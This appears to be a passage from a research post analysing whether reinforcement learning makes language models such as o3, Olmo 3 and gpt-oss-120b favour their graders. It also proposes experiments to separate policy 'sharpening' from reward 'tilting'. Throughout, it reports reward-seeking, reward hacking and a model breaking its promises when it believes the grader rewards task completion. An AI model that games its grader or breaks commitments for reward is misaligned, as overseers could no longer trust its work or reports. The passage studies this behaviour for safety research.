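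The null result is evidence against the claim that this kind of training always makes models follow their graders. It is weaker evidence about o3, because the two models were trained differently and Olmo's training may have lacked whatever rewarded attention to the grader in OpenAI's tasks. Højmark and colleagues had also warned that a null result on a new model is ambiguous. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking could just mean that training on the documents had not worked.

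The result does not support sharpening as a general explanation either. If reinforcement learning sharpened Olmo's policy and the model already favored its grader, the gap should have grown. It stayed flat, perhaps because the policy hardly sharpened or because the model had no initial preference to amplify. Others can investigate this because vigji published the code, the documents, the finetuned adapters (small sets of added weights) and every output.

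### What would decide the question for each model

For o3, the most useful missing measurement is the promise-breaking test on the model from before reinforcement learning, after the same finetuning. Each condition would give its own estimate of how much the reward's weight grew:

m = (late log-odds − reference log-odds) / (early log-odds − reference log-odds)

If tilting explains the change, the two estimates should agree and exceed 1. If the original model broke its promise in 29% of runs under both beliefs, both estimates would be about 5.6, and a fixed reward could explain the change. If it instead broke its promise in 45% of runs when the grader rewarded completion, tilting could not explain the change, because the same reward would have had to lower the rate to 40% and then raise it to 87%.

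OpenAI could also measure sharpening inside the promise-breaking test without designing new tasks, because the agent writes Python code there and the team already scores its style. Comparing the style choices of the early and late checkpoints before finetuning, prompt by prompt, would give an estimate of k. A value near 2 would suggest that the fall from 24% to 9% was mostly sharpening, while a value near 1 would suggest that the documents themselves had a stronger effect on the late model in both directions.

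To test whether sharpening explains the style results, the team would need two authorities other than the grader, with a clear gap between them at the early checkpoint. They could create this gap by finetuning both checkpoints to favour users over the leadership, as they did with gpt-oss-120b. Sharpening would be enough to explain the results if this gap and the grader gap later grew by the same factor, but not if only the grader gap grew.

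Researchers could test this explanation for the reward-hacking models with a temperature sweep. They would take the original gpt-oss-120b, finetuned on the documents, and lower its temperature until its neutral choices were as one-sided as the reward hacker's. If its grader gap then came close to 86 points, sharpening could explain the reward hacker's gap without a stronger preference for its grader. If the gap stayed near 33, sharpening would explain very little.

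The Olmo 3 result first needs a positive control. Someone could train the model to follow its grader, apply the same documents and check that the method detects that preference. The null result is informative about reward-seeking only if the method passes this test. The next step would then be to compare log-probabilities on neutral choices before and after reinforcement learning. If the policy sharpened substantially while a clearly positive grader gap stayed the same, that would be evidence that sharpening alone doesn't produce the rise seen in o3.
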